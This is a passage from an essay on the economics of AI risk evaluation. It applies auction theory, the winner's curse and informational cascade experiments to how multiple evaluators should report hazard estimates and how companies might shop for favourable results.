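At p = 0.9, that is 10 percent with one bank and 88 percent with twenty. No bank has become any less careful.

Shaffer stresses that the banks in this model can't tell which applicants other banks have already rejected. Suppose half of all applicants are good risks and every test is right 90 percent of the time. Then 90 percent of those who pass at the first bank they try are good, but only half of those who pass at a second bank after failing at the first are good, because they have one result in favour and one against. A bank that can't see the earlier rejection treats both groups alike. New banks do worst because they also attract the backlog of applicants whom every existing bank has rejected.

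Shaffer also asks what would happen if all the banks used one shared test, so that a rejection at one was a rejection everywhere. With twenty banks, a shared test that is right only 53 percent of the time leads to the same rate of loan losses as separate tests that are right 90 percent of the time. But the shared test turns away almost half the good applicants, whereas nearly every good applicant eventually passes one of the separate tests. Assuming that most borrowers are good and that bad ones repay fairly well, Shaffer finds that the shared test must be almost 90 percent accurate to be as profitable as the separate ones. A common test for AI models would likewise stop companies from shopping around for a favorable evaluator, but every evaluator would make the same mistakes.

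Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation, because the rating agency doesn't lend any money. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a seller of securities who can collect several ratings and publish the most favourable. Published ratings are then too high even though every agency's rating is right on average, and investors in the model don't allow for the selection. The bias grows with the number of agencies, which raises m_n, and with the complexity of the security, which raises σ because agencies disagree more about complicated securities.

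People who write about AI auditing mostly worry about a different problem, which is that companies can reward auditors for being lenient. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that auditors whom companies choose and pay may want repeat business. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls developers picking their own safety auditors a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes today's evaluators as dependent on company goodwill.

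Such pressure could make every auditor's estimates too low, which would add to the shared error b. Giving auditors secure funding and access would help prevent this, but it would not reduce σ·m_n, which appears even when every auditor is honest and independent. Removing σ·m_n requires either preventing the company from choosing among finished reports or making sure that readers see all of them.

A company can shop for a favorable result even with a single evaluator, by repeating the test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which each company publishes its highest benchmark score so far, to imitate how companies report in public. If the underlying ability never changed, the best score from forty independent rounds would overstate it by about 2.2 standard errors. A company that reran a hazard test forty times and kept the lowest result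 would understate the hazard by the same amount.

### A clock for safety claims

In the Japanese auction, bidders learn from one another's exits, and evaluators could do the same. For example, a chair could read out increasingly strong claims about a model, such as that its risk is below 1 in 10, then below 1 in 20, then below 1 in 50. Each evaluator would endorse the claims until it reached one it couldn't accept, then withdraw publicly and permanently. By the time only the most lenient evaluator was left, it would have seen every stricter one withdraw.

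Suppose three equally reliable evaluators, A, B and C, each have their own evidence, which points to risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 respectively. With a flat prior, the best estimate from all their evidence is the average on the logarithmic scale, or 1 in 1,000. Each evaluator follows the bidders' rule and works out its limit as if everyone who hasn't dropped out had the same evidence as it does.

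A withdraws when the claim reaches 1 in 100, which lets B and C infer A's estimate. B averages A's estimate with its own, counting its own twice because C is still in and C's estimate is unknown. This moves B's limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 460. The same calculation moves C's limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,200. When B withdraws at 1 in 460, C works out B's original estimate, averages all three estimates and stops at 1 in 1,000. In a sealed report, C would have written 1 in 10,000.

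The auction would have ended when B left, with C's evidence still hidden. The chair can instead let C continue to its own limit, so that the final claim reflects everyone's evidence.

| | Open auction | Clock for safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | Value of the object | Hazard of the model |
| First to leave | Lowest estimate of value | Highest estimate of hazard |
| Last to remain | Pays for the object and owns it | Pays nothing and owns nothing |
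| End | When the runner-up leaves | When the last evaluator withdraws |
| Cost of staying in too long | The bidder may overpay | None, unless someone adds a penalty |
| Who suffers from an uncorrected error | The winner | Anyone the model harms |

Milgrom and Weber's revenue theorem doesn't transfer. Evaluators pay no price, so there is nothing for the theorem to rank.

The informational value of the exits does carry over to evaluators, and it depends on weaker assumptions than the theorem. If an evaluator knows how to use its evidence, having more can't increase the average squared error of its best estimate, whether or not the signals are affiliated. In the example of the tract with three separate plots, the first exit was informative even though it earned the seller nothing extra. Three evaluators who tested for three unrelated dangers would be in the same position as those bidders, and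 an official who wanted to know the total risk would care about what they learned.

The bidders' reason to be careful doesn't carry over to evaluators either. A bidder lowers her sealed bid because she loses money if she overpays, and the banks in Broecker's model lose money on bad loans. An evaluator asked for its best estimate has no such reason to adjust for the chance that someone will select its report. Its sealed estimate may be reasonable given its own evidence, so the reader who selects it has to make the adjustment.

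The clock also works only if evaluators follow the rule for withdrawing. If they all want the final claim to be accurate, none of them gains by breaking the rule, because following it already gives the best estimate from their combined evidence. But an evaluator that wants to please the company can stay in and keep endorsing stronger claims without a bidder's risk of overpaying for the object. The other evaluators' exits would at least be on record, so a reader could see that the last claim had only one supporter.

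### Two evaluators

The effect of disclosure is easiest to calculate with two evaluators. If their private errors are independent with standard deviation σ and they have no shared error, the lower of their two sealed reports is 0.564σ too low on average.

Now let the second evaluator see x₁ before reporting. It trusts both estimates equally, so it reports their mean, (x₁ + x₂)/2. If x₂ is above x₁, the first report is the more lenient. If x₂ is below x₁, the second report is the more lenient, but it has moved only half the distance from x₁ to x₂. The more lenient report is therefore

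x₁ + ½ min(0, x₂ − x₁).

The first term is right on average. Without the ½, the expression would be the lower of the two sealed reports, which averages 0.564σ below the true value. The ½ reduces that error to 0.282σ. When a typical private error is a factor of ten, the more lenient report is too low by an average factor of about 1.9 with open reports, compared with 3.7 with sealed reports.

The last report is always the mean of both estimates, so its average error is zero and its standard deviation is 0.71σ. Disclosure therefore halves the curse for someone who picks the lower report and removes it for someone who uses the last one.

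This assumes that the second evaluator weights the two estimates correctly, but people who see someone else's answer often give it too much weight.

### Why not just pool the sealed reports?

A reader who has both sealed reports can average them herself and get exactly the number the second evaluator would have reported after seeing the first report, with the same zero average error and the same spread. Similarly, anyone who has the three sealed estimates can run the clock on paper and arrive at 1 in 1,000, without asking the evaluators to watch one another.

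Sealed reports may even be easier to use. If a reader of open reports doesn't know that the second report already includes the first, and averages the two, she gives the first evaluator's estimate three quarters of the weight. The standard deviation of her average then rises from 0.71σ to 0.79σ. With sealed reports, she can choose the weights and still see how far the evaluators disagreed.

Voting theory has a related result that doesn't require a reader to pool the reports. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) asks whether people vote better when later voters can see earlier votes. Suppose five evaluators vote on a release that needs three approvals. An evaluator's vote changes the outcome only if the other four split two against two, so a strategic voter assumes such a split even in a secret ballot. If the vote is open and she sees two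 early approvals, she has more information about the model. But her vote still matters only if the next two evaluators reject the release, which she has already assumed, so the early approvals need not change her vote.

Dekel and Piccione prove that if a simultaneous vote has an equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy and uses their own evidence, it is also an equilibrium when they vote in turn, in any order. When release requires unanimous approval, essentially all the equilibria are the same in every order. A voter's choice affects the outcome only if all the others approve. In a secret ballot she assumes that they do, and in an open one the last voter can see whether they did.

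The theorem for majority votes shows that voters can behave the same way in both formats, but not that they will, since an open vote may have other equilibria. It also assumes that voters make the right inference about when their vote matters. Kagel and Levin's bidders had to make a similar inference in a sealed auction, and many lost money because they didn't. If evaluators are no better at it, seeing the others' judgements may help them in a way the theorem leaves out.

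### When disclosure still adds something

The pooling objection assumes that a reader has all the reports and combines them sensibly. A company that shops for approval breaks this assumption by showing the reader only the report it likes. Sealing makes this easier, because the second evaluator doesn't know that the first refused approval. If evaluators could see earlier refusals, even a reader who looked at only one report would benefit. Publishing every sealed report would also solve the problem, provided that readers pooled them and the company couldn't start an evaluation in secret. Milgrom and Weber's bidders treat a seller's silence as bad news, but readers can treat a company's silence that way only if they know an evaluation took place.

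Pooling can also fail because a number or a vote leaves out too much. Dekel and Piccione give an example with three voters, a proposal that needs two votes, and three possible signals: good, middling and bad. A bad signal proves that the proposal is harmful, but if only one voter sees it, her secret "no" can't stop two others with good signals from passing the proposal. If she votes first and the others know that her "no" means she saw a bad signal, they can vote the proposal down. With the numbers Dekel and Piccione chose, this raises the average value of the outcome by only about one percent, and they accept that voting in sequence would be unnecessary if the voters could talk. Their model also allows sequential voting to matter when some voters are better informed than others or there are more than two options. Evaluators may well differ in their access to an AI model, and the options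 may include a limited release or further tests.

Hazard estimates have the same weakness. Suppose one evaluator reports 1 in 100 because it found a prompt that draws out a dangerous ability, and another reports 1 in 10,000 because it found nothing. A reader who takes the geometric mean gets 1 in 1,000. If the second evaluator tries the prompt and it works, both should report roughly 1 in 100. If the first evaluator's result turns out to be a scoring error, both should report roughly 1 in 10,000. The sealed numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both.

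The evaluators could describe their evidence in sealed reports, and for some disagreements that would be enough. But the reader may lack the skill or model access needed to check it, while the other evaluator has both. Bostrom and colleagues also caution that people often still disagree after discussing everything they can easily explain, and that some information is dangerous to share. A prompt that reliably draws out a dangerous ability could be an example.

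Disclosure can also change what evidence evaluators collect. Suppose a weakness may lie in any of ten areas, and a second evaluator has the resources to test only one thoroughly. If it sees nothing from the first evaluator, it has a one in ten chance of picking the right area. If the first evaluator has noticed something odd in that area and tells the second, the second can test there straight away. With sealed reports, that test may never be run, and a reader who pools the reports afterwards can't recover the missing result.

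Here, the second evaluator needs the odd finding and the list of areas already tested. It can test the right area just as well without knowing that the first evaluator put the overall risk at 1 in 100.

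## Experiments on learning from visible rather than hidden judgements

An evaluator that sees no other reports can still allow for the chance that someone will select its own. Rosalsky (2025), writing for NPR about the revised edition of Thaler's book, quotes Thaler's advice that bidders ask, "if I win the auction, will I be happy?" That question is about an event that hasn't happened yet, and people may answer it badly. If people reason better about a judgement once they have seen it, that is a reason to show evaluators one another's judgements as well as their evidence. Economists have tested whether people do so, using votes, prices and bids.

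### One inference, seen and unseen

*Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) uses a simple game to isolate the inference. Two players consider a barrel of ten apples. There is an even chance that all ten are good; otherwise, between one and nine are bad. Each player draws an apple, looks at it privately and puts it back, then accepts or rejects the barrel. The first player has priority, so the second can get the barrel only if the first rejects it. A player wins a prize for getting a good barrel or avoiding a bad one.

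The second player should always reject the barrel, even after drawing a good apple, because her choice matters only if the first player has rejected it. Everyone knows that the first player, a computer, rejects only after drawing a bad apple, which proves that the barrel is bad.

Louis had 97 students in Zurich play the second role for 40 rounds, with no feedback until the end. In some rounds they chose without seeing the computer's choice, and in others they had just seen it reject the barrel. The right answer was the same in both cases. After drawing a good apple, students correctly rejected the barrel 31.4 percent of the time when the computer's choice was hidden and 60.3 percent of the time when they could see it. They still accepted the barrel about 40 percent of the time after seeing proof that it was bad.

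About a third of the students did better when they could see the computer's choice. The rest behaved the same way in both conditions, with half always rejecting and half following their own apple. Louis also let students pay a tenth of the prize to see the computer's choice. From who paid, he concludes that the students who improved had understood all along that a rejection by the computer was bad news, but had failed to notice that their own choice counted only in that case. He also fitted a statistical model to the same choices, with less encouraging results. It places between a quarter and a third of students in this group, and most of the others in a group that doesn't connect the computer's choice with what the computer saw.

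An evaluator is in the second player's position if one approval is enough to release a model.

### Votes, prices and beliefs

Voters who can't see the other votes have to imagine a close result and work out what it would reveal about the others' information. Economists call mistakes in this kind of reasoning failures of contingent thinking, and *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews the experiments on them. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) tested for these mistakes in voting and found that between 50 and 80 percent of subjects voted badly, depending on how much feedback they got. Most of the errors came from having to imagine the other votes, and subjects drew the same inference more easily from votes they had seen. Dekel and Piccione's theorem, under which the order of voting need not matter, assumes that voters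 can draw the inference equally well from imagined and observed votes.

Traders make a similar mistake. A high price suggests that other traders have good news, which should make a buyer willing to pay more. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021), in *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices*, compared traders who placed orders for each possible price in advance with traders who saw the price first. Those who ordered in advance neglected what they could infer from a price about others' information, while those who saw the price first reacted to it roughly as theory predicts.

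Aina, Amelio and Brütt ran an experiment in which people only had to update a belief, a task closer to an evaluator's work than bidding is. They found that people treat a hypothetical signal as less informative than one they have received. In principle, the same signal should lead to the same belief whether it is imagined or received.

A sealed form might get some of the same benefit by asking evaluators a hypothetical question, such as "What would your estimate be if everyone else's turned out to be higher?" In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2024) compared the usual presentation of several problems with one that focused subjects on the cases in which their choice mattered. The usual presentation accounted for much of the overbidding in auctions. If Aina and colleagues are right, evaluators would still adjust too little when answering a hypothetical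 question.

In *Hypothetical Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, Moser gave bidders feedback about their bids before they committed to them. Moser found that this reduced both overbidding and underbidding but also had some negative effects.

### Announcing an estimate in a sealed auction

One rejection is conclusive in the barrel game, but bidders at an auction have several noisy estimates to interpret. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied the effect of making one of these estimates public in a sealed first-price auction. Each bidder's estimate fell within a known distance ε of the true value. All the bidders had taken part in at least one earlier experiment.

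Without an announcement, bidders in groups of three or four made $4.32 per auction, compared with a predicted $7.48. In groups of six or seven they lost $0.54, although theory predicted a profit of $4.82. In the small groups, 19 percent of the highest bids were above the item's expected value to the bidder with the highest estimate, compared with 54 percent in the large groups.

Kagel and Levin then announced the lowest estimate before the bidding. In small groups, this raised the seller's revenue by 38 percent of the increase that theory predicted. In large groups, theory predicted an increase of $1.78, but revenue fell by $1.79.

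An example with seven bidders and an ε of $12 shows why the same announcement can have opposite effects. On average, the highest estimate is $9 too high and the lowest is $9 too low. Bidders who follow the equilibrium rule take about $12 off their estimates, so the winner pays about $3 less than the item is worth. The announcement makes them compete harder, which halves that profit and raises the price by $1.50.

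Now suppose that bidders bid their own estimates. The winner pays $9 too much. If she learns the lowest estimate and bids the average of that and her own, she pays the right price on average, and the seller's revenue falls by $9. Real bidders are somewhere between these extremes. The fall in revenue is a loss for the seller, but it brings the price closer to the true value, which helps anyone who wants an accurate estimate.

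Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999) pointed out in a comment that Kagel and Levin's benchmark bidding rule for the announced auctions was not an equilibrium. Kagel and Levin accepted this, but reported that the correct benchmark predicts an even larger increase in revenue, so the fall in revenue in large groups is further from theory than they first thought.

Oil leases may show the same effect outside the laboratory. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that companies earned higher returns on tracts next to a known oil find than on unexplored ones, even when they didn't own the neighbouring tract and so knew less than the company that did. Kagel and Levin suggest that some of the drilling news had become public and had corrected the overbidding. Another explanation is that companies accept lower returns on unexplored tracts because what they find there will help them bid for nearby tracts.

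### Open auctions against sealed ones

In an open auction, bidders have to work out the lowest estimate from the price at which the first bidder drops out. *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions* (Levin, Kagel and Richard, 1996) compared Japanese auctions with sealed first-price auctions. The table gives averages in dollars per auction.

| Bidders | ε | Winner's profit, sealed | Winner's profit, open | Change in revenue, open minus sealed | Predicted change |
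|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, inexperienced | 6 | −2.13 | −0.58 | −1.54 | +1.54 |
| 4, inexperienced | 12 | −1.32 | −0.78 | −0.54 | +2.76 |
| 4, inexperienced | 24 | +1.20 | +0.11 | +1.09 | +8.10 |
| 7, inexperienced | 6 | −3.85 | −1.87 | −1.98 | +0.10 |
| 7, inexperienced | 12 | −3.75 | −1.80 | −1.95 | +1.08 |
| 4, very experienced | 18 | +3.37 | +1.16 | +2.21 | +3.96 |
| 4, very experienced | 30 | +8.45 | +7.25 | +1.20 | +2.98 |
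| 7, very experienced | 18 | +0.76 | +1.01 | −0.25 | +2.85 |

Wherever inexperienced bidders lost money in the sealed auction, they lost less in the open one, and the seller earned less. Very experienced bidders in groups of four had mostly stopped overpaying, and the open auction raised revenue, as Milgrom and Weber's theorem predicts. In groups of seven, experienced bidders still earned only about a fifth of the predicted profit in the sealed auction, and opening the auction barely changed revenue. Only three of the eight changes in revenue are statistically significant at the 5 percent level: the falls of $1.54 and $1.98 and the rise of $2.21.

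In theory, when errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, a remaining bidder should average her own estimate with the lowest one and ignore all later exits. Levin and colleagues found that bidders instead relied on their own estimate and the most recent exit price, and gave their own estimate less weight as more rivals left. They would behave this way if they were averaging their own estimate with those of everyone who had dropped out.

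In this experiment, simple averaging led to nearly the same prices as the equilibrium rule, and it doesn't require bidders to understand the winner's curse. Bidders who have left the auction tend to have lower estimates, so a remaining bidder who averages their estimates with her own lowers her limit.

In some additional open auctions with six inexperienced bidders, the experimenters announced the lowest estimate at the start. Bidders made $1.56 on average, compared with an average loss of $1.55 when they had to infer that estimate from the first bidder's exit. The difference is only weakly significant, but it suggests that evaluators would learn more from a colleague's actual figure than from seeing when that colleague drops out of a clock auction.

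The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of what bidders can see, because first-price and open auctions also set the price differently. An open clock may also prevent mistakes unrelated to what other bidders know. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, studied bidders who knew exactly what the item was worth to them and so had nothing to learn from one another about its value. Sealed second-price auctions still produced prices persistently above the prediction, while open auctions came much closer to it.

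### Changing only what bidders can see

Offerman, Romagnoli and Ziegler (2020), in *Why are open ascending auctions popular?*, removed that weakness. They ran two ascending auction formats with the same clock and price rule, but showed bidders each exit and its price in only one of them. Groups of five students bid for items whose values averaged 100 points, with a standard deviation of 25. Each student's estimate of the value had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 35. A hundred students took part in each format, for 30 rounds.

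The average price was about the same with hidden exits (103.4) as with visible ones (103.9). Surprisingly, visible exits made the price less accurate. Offerman and colleagues measured accuracy by the average squared distance between the price and the item's true value. The square root of that average gives a typical error in points.

| | Typical error of the price |
|---|---|
| All five estimates combined correctly | 13.9 |
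| Best use of the exits that bidders saw | 17.8 |
| Hidden exits, actual bids | 20.3 |
| Visible exits, actual bids | 21.9 |
| Always guessing the average value | 22.0 |

With visible exits, the price was hardly more accurate than a guess by someone who had seen no estimates at all.

Part of the problem was that bidders could learn little from early exits. A bidder with a low estimate can stay in for a while at almost no risk, because she can still leave when the others do. Some bidders did this and others didn't, and their rivals couldn't tell them apart. Offerman and colleagues attributed some of this behavior to spite, since students who had scored as more selfish in a separate test tended to stay longer when others were watching. If an evaluator delayed withdrawing from a safety claim to please a company, its exit would be similarly hard to interpret.

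Bidders also misused the information they had. By the fourth exit, the bidder who left was giving the previous exit price about six times as much weight as her own estimate. She should have weighted them about equally to predict the item's value. Most of her private evidence therefore had little effect on the price.

Offerman and colleagues tested a third format, in which another hundred students could call out bids of any size. The average price rose to 112.2 and the typical error to 30.3 points. The bids contained about as much information as the exits on the visible clock, but bidders made even worse use of it. Many bid far above the current price, and students prone to overvaluing things they already owned lost more when they won.

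These results are less favourable to disclosure than those of Levin and colleagues, and they come from a cleaner comparison. They are also consistent with the barrel game, where Louis's students saw the choice of a computer that followed a known rule, so a rejection could mean only one thing, whereas Offerman's students had to guess the reasons behind other students' choices. Seeing a judgement helps people make an inference they would otherwise miss, but they also need to know how the other person reached that judgement. The price is an imperfect measure of what the group learned because it depends on when one bidder, the runner-up, leaves.

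*An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game* (Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ascending clock does not prevent the winner's curse by itself. Two bidders each hold a wallet containing 30 or 80 tokens, and they bid for the combined contents. In equilibrium, each stays until the price reaches twice the contents of her own wallet. The 48 subjects, mostly undergraduates, bid closer to the contents of their own wallet plus 55 tokens, the average wallet. Prices averaged 102.33 instead of the predicted 85, and winners lost money in 31 percent of the 480 auctions. When both wallets held 30 tokens, winners lost money 84 percent of the time. Subjects showed no sign of learning over 20 rounds. With only two bidders, each auction ended at the first exit, so no one could learn from an earlier exit while still bidding.

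### From bidders to evaluators

Hansen and Lott argued in 1991 that the laboratory bidders might overbid deliberately because they couldn't lose more than their starting balance. Kagel and Levin replied that this motive should be stronger in small groups, whereas overbidding was worse in large ones. Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, repeated the experiments with almost no bankruptcies. Their bidders had a steady income from other auctions and had agreed to work off any final debt by photocopying and running errands. The results were largely the same, so the overbidding looks like a mistake in reasoning, which an evaluator with no money at stake could also make.

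Besides knowing the size of the errors, bidders knew that everyone's estimate was equally reliable, which evaluators can't assume. Knowing that someone else is better informed doesn't seem to be enough to make people more careful. In another experiment, Kagel and Levin told bidders in sealed auctions that one rival knew the exact value of the item. Inexperienced bidders bid about as aggressively as they did against equally informed rivals. In the groups of four with the smallest errors, 94 percent of the highest bids from the less informed bidders were too high to break even on average. An evaluator that knows a rival has deeper access to a model may likewise not allow for that access until it sees the rival's result.

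Evaluators might not make mistakes of the same size, or even in the same direction, as bidders in the oil-lease experiments. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares auctions for an item of unknown value with equivalent auctions in which the unknown is a probability. It reports that subjects overbid in the first kind but bid below the equilibrium in the second, so winners in the second suffered less from the winner's curse. Because hazard estimates are probabilities, there may be less error for disclosure to correct than the oil-lease experiments suggest.

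Feedback is the largest difference between these auctions and evaluations of AI risk. After each auction, Kagel and Levin showed bidders the true value, every bid and the estimate behind it. Even so, about 41 percent of inexperienced bidders went bankrupt. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) attributes the later improvement partly to experience and partly to the departure of the worst bidders. Evaluators of rare catastrophes get almost no feedback. A year without a disaster has a probability of 99 percent if a model's annual chance of causing one is 1 in 100, and 99.9 percent if it is 1 in 1,000, so such a year gives an evaluator almost no way to tell which estimate was right.

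Louis's students had no feedback either, yet they did much better when they could see the computer's choice, so this benefit of disclosure doesn't depend on learning from past mistakes. But one visible choice isn't enough to learn how reliable another evaluator is, and evaluators can't judge each other's record on catastrophes without outcomes to check.

Nearly all these subjects were students working alone, but evaluators work in organisations, which can undo a correction that one person has learned. Kagel and Levin tell of a major oil company whose bidding department began to bid lower relative to its geologists' estimates. When the company stopped winning tracts, the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates.

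## How visible judgements produce herding

An evaluator that sees others' judgements can use evidence it would otherwise have to guess. But once its report depends on theirs, the next evaluator learns less from that report. A group can lose evidence this way even if nobody reasons badly.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose, one after another, between two unfamiliar restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person with the only tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner can infer what that tip was. Her own tip for B cancels it, so she falls back on the starting odds and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns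 nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have known about it and gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her a "herd externality".

### A queue of verdicts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such a queue settles on the wrong choice. It uses the term "informational cascade" for when people act the same way regardless of their own evidence.

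Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each evaluator's tests independently give the right answer with probability p = 0.7. The evaluators announce "safe" or "dangerous" in turn. Each hears the earlier verdicts but doesn't see the test results behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence they have is evenly balanced.

Evaluator A follows its tests and says "safe". If B's tests agree, B also says "safe". If B's tests point to danger, the two results cancel and B tosses a coin. If both evaluators say "safe", C knows that A's tests were favourable and that B's probably were, so the chance that the model is safe is 75 percent. If C's own tests point to danger, that chance is still 57 percent, so C says "safe" whatever its tests show. D therefore learns nothing from C's verdict and is in the same position as C, as is every later evaluator. If A and B had disagreed,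 their verdicts would have cancelled and C would have relied on its own tests.

After two verdicts, the queue has settled on the right answer with probability p(p+1)/2 and on the wrong one with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. With probability p(1−p) it hasn't settled. At p = 0.7 these come to 59.5, 19.5 and 21 percent. An unsettled queue starts again from the beginning, so the chance that it eventually settles on the right answer is

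p(p+1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] = 0.753,

and it settles on the wrong one 24.7 percent of the time. With five sealed verdicts, a majority is wrong only if at most two are right. The probability of that is

(1−p)⁵ + 5p(1−p)⁴ + 10p²(1−p)³ = 0.163.

| Evaluators | Majority wrong, sealed verdicts | Majority wrong, verdicts in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 24.9% |
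| 11 | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 24.7% |

*Each evaluator's own tests are right 70 percent of the time; evaluators toss a coin when the evidence is balanced.*

The queue stops improving because, on average, only about two and a half evaluators report before copying begins. How much accuracy is lost depends on what evaluators do when the evidence is balanced. If B always follows its own tests in that case, the majority in a queue of five is wrong 18.1 percent of the time. A very long queue settles on the wrong answer 15.5 percent of the time, which is still only slightly better than five sealed verdicts.

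Herding gets worse when the first evaluator is slightly better than the rest. If A's tests are right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, B defers to A even when its own tests disagree. Every later evaluator does the same, so the whole queue is wrong whenever A is, which is 29 percent of the time. This is a reason to have the most respected evaluator report last.

In their survey of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention a study in which patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had refused them. They also point out that people eventually stop gathering evidence if it takes even a little money or effort. An evaluator that has seen several clean reports might skip an expensive test.

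### Coarse verdicts and fine estimates

The queue loses evidence partly because a verdict of "safe" can mean "almost certainly safe" or "just about safe". *On the convergence of informational cascades* (Lee, 1993) studies how much this matters. According to the summary in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010), people who reason correctly end up at the truth if they can choose from a continuous range of actions, because each action reveals exactly what the person believes. If they have only a short list of possible actions, they can all settle on the wrong one.

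Hazard estimates work the same way. Suppose evaluators call a model's risk "low" if their best estimate is below 1 in 1,000. They start from a flat prior, and their private errors are normal on the log10 scale with σ = 1. Evaluator A estimates 1 in 1,100 and says "low". Evaluator B's own evidence suggests 1 in 200, five times the limit. B knows only that A's estimate was below 1 in 1,000, possibly far below. Averaging over the possibilities, B should say "low" if its own estimate is no more than about 7.3 times the limit, so it does. If A had published its figure, B would have averaged the two estimates on the log scale, got 1 in 470 and not said "low".

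When evaluators' errors are normally distributed, an evaluator can always find something alarming enough to outweigh the earlier verdicts, so copying never becomes total. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains that groups with such evidence eventually reach the truth, but may take so long that an observer couldn't distinguish this from never reaching it.

Adding one more grade doesn't necessarily help. In an example from the survey, the truth is either 0 or 1, and each person has evidence that is 70 percent reliable. They each choose a number from 0 to 1 and lose the square of its distance from the truth, so the best choice is the option nearest their belief. If ½ is the only option between 0 and 1, the first person chooses it whatever her evidence, because her belief is either 0.3 or 0.7. Everyone after her does the same, and the group learns nothing. A scale of "safe", "unclear"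 and "dangerous" could have this effect. With five evenly spaced options, she chooses ¼ or ¾, which reveals her evidence, and the group's eventual typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Weaker evidence needs a much finer scale. When it is only 51 percent reliable, 49 options are no better than three.

A fine scale prevents herding only if people also have a reason to use the points in between. In Banerjee's main model, the options form a continuous line, but only one point on it earns a reward. Someone unsure which of two points is right gains nothing by choosing a point between them, so she copies one of them, and herds form. If half the people have a tip and half of the tips are right, then in a third of cases nobody finds the right point, however many people try. Banerjee contrasts this with a case where people estimate the mean of a normal distribution and lose more the further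 their estimates are from it. Those estimates converge on the true mean.

Five evaluators who report estimates in turn can do as well as five who report under seal. If each works out the private estimates behind the earlier reports and weights them equally with their own, the last report is the average of all five private estimates, with a mean squared error of 0.20σ².

This also explains why exits from a Japanese auction reveal more than a queue of yes-or-no verdicts. If a bidder follows the equilibrium rule, the price at which she leaves reveals her signal exactly. A verdict of "low" is like learning only that a bidder was still in at one price. The advantage shrinks if bidders leave for other reasons, as Offerman's students did.

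### Buyers approached one at a time

*Herding and the Winner's Curse in Markets with Sequential Bids* (Neeman and Orosel, 1999) combines the two problems in one model. A seller approaches buyers one at a time, as an inventor might approach investors. The object's quality is either high or low, and high quality makes it worth more to every buyer. Each buyer gets a favourable or unfavourable signal about the quality, sees all earlier bids, and then either declines or bids at least as much as the highest bid so far. The seller can approach someone new, return to an earlier buyer, accept a bid or give up.

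Suppose the object is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. Buyer 1 gets a favourable signal, so the object is worth $70 to her. If she bids $70, the seller can hold on to her bid while he tries buyer 2. Buyer 2 would outbid her if his signal were favourable, so she would win only if it were unfavourable, and she would then pay $70 for an object now worth $50. To avoid this winner's curse, she bids $50.

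Buyer 2 gets an unfavourable signal and declines. Buyer 3 gets a favourable one, which makes the object worth $70 to her. But she also has to allow for the winner's curse, which lowers that to $50, no more than the existing bid. So she declines, as she would have with an unfavourable signal. Every later buyer would do the same, so the seller stops asking. If he values the object at $60, he keeps it, even if all the remaining buyers would have had favourable signals.

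Buyers in this example can bid any amount, but they still herd, because allowing for the winner's curse makes buyers with good and bad news respond in the same way. The number of refusals it takes before buyers herd depends on the signals. When favourable and unfavourable signals are equally informative, one refusal after a favourable signal is enough. If half of good objects but only 1 percent of bad ones produce a favourable signal, it takes six.

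Herding is one of three classes of equilibrium that Neeman and Orosel describe. In another, each buyer with good news assumes that all later buyers will have bad news. If four buyers all have good news, the bids rise from $15.50 to $50, $84.50 and $96.70. Nobody herds, and the price reflects all the evidence, except sometimes the last buyer's. Neeman and Orosel find this more plausible when there are few buyers, and herding more plausible when there are many. In the third class, the group learns nothing because the first buyer bids very low whether her news is good or bad, and nobody raises the bid. Anyone who did would reveal good news and set off competition that took away her profit. Neeman and Orosel consider this class unappealing because it relies on buyers passing up chances that could only help them.

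They then compare the procedure with the Japanese version of the English auction. The seller earns at least as much on average by approaching buyers in turn, even if the buyers herd. This doesn't contradict Milgrom and Weber, who compared the open auction only with the standard sealed auctions.

Suppose there are five buyers and only buyer 1 has a favourable signal. Given all five signals, the object is worth $7.30. If every signal were unfavourable, it would be worth $1.40. If the auction clock starts at $1.40, the other four buyers leave at once and buyer 1 pays $1.40. If the seller instead approaches the buyers in turn and they herd, he gets $50 from buyer 1 as soon as buyer 2 declines.

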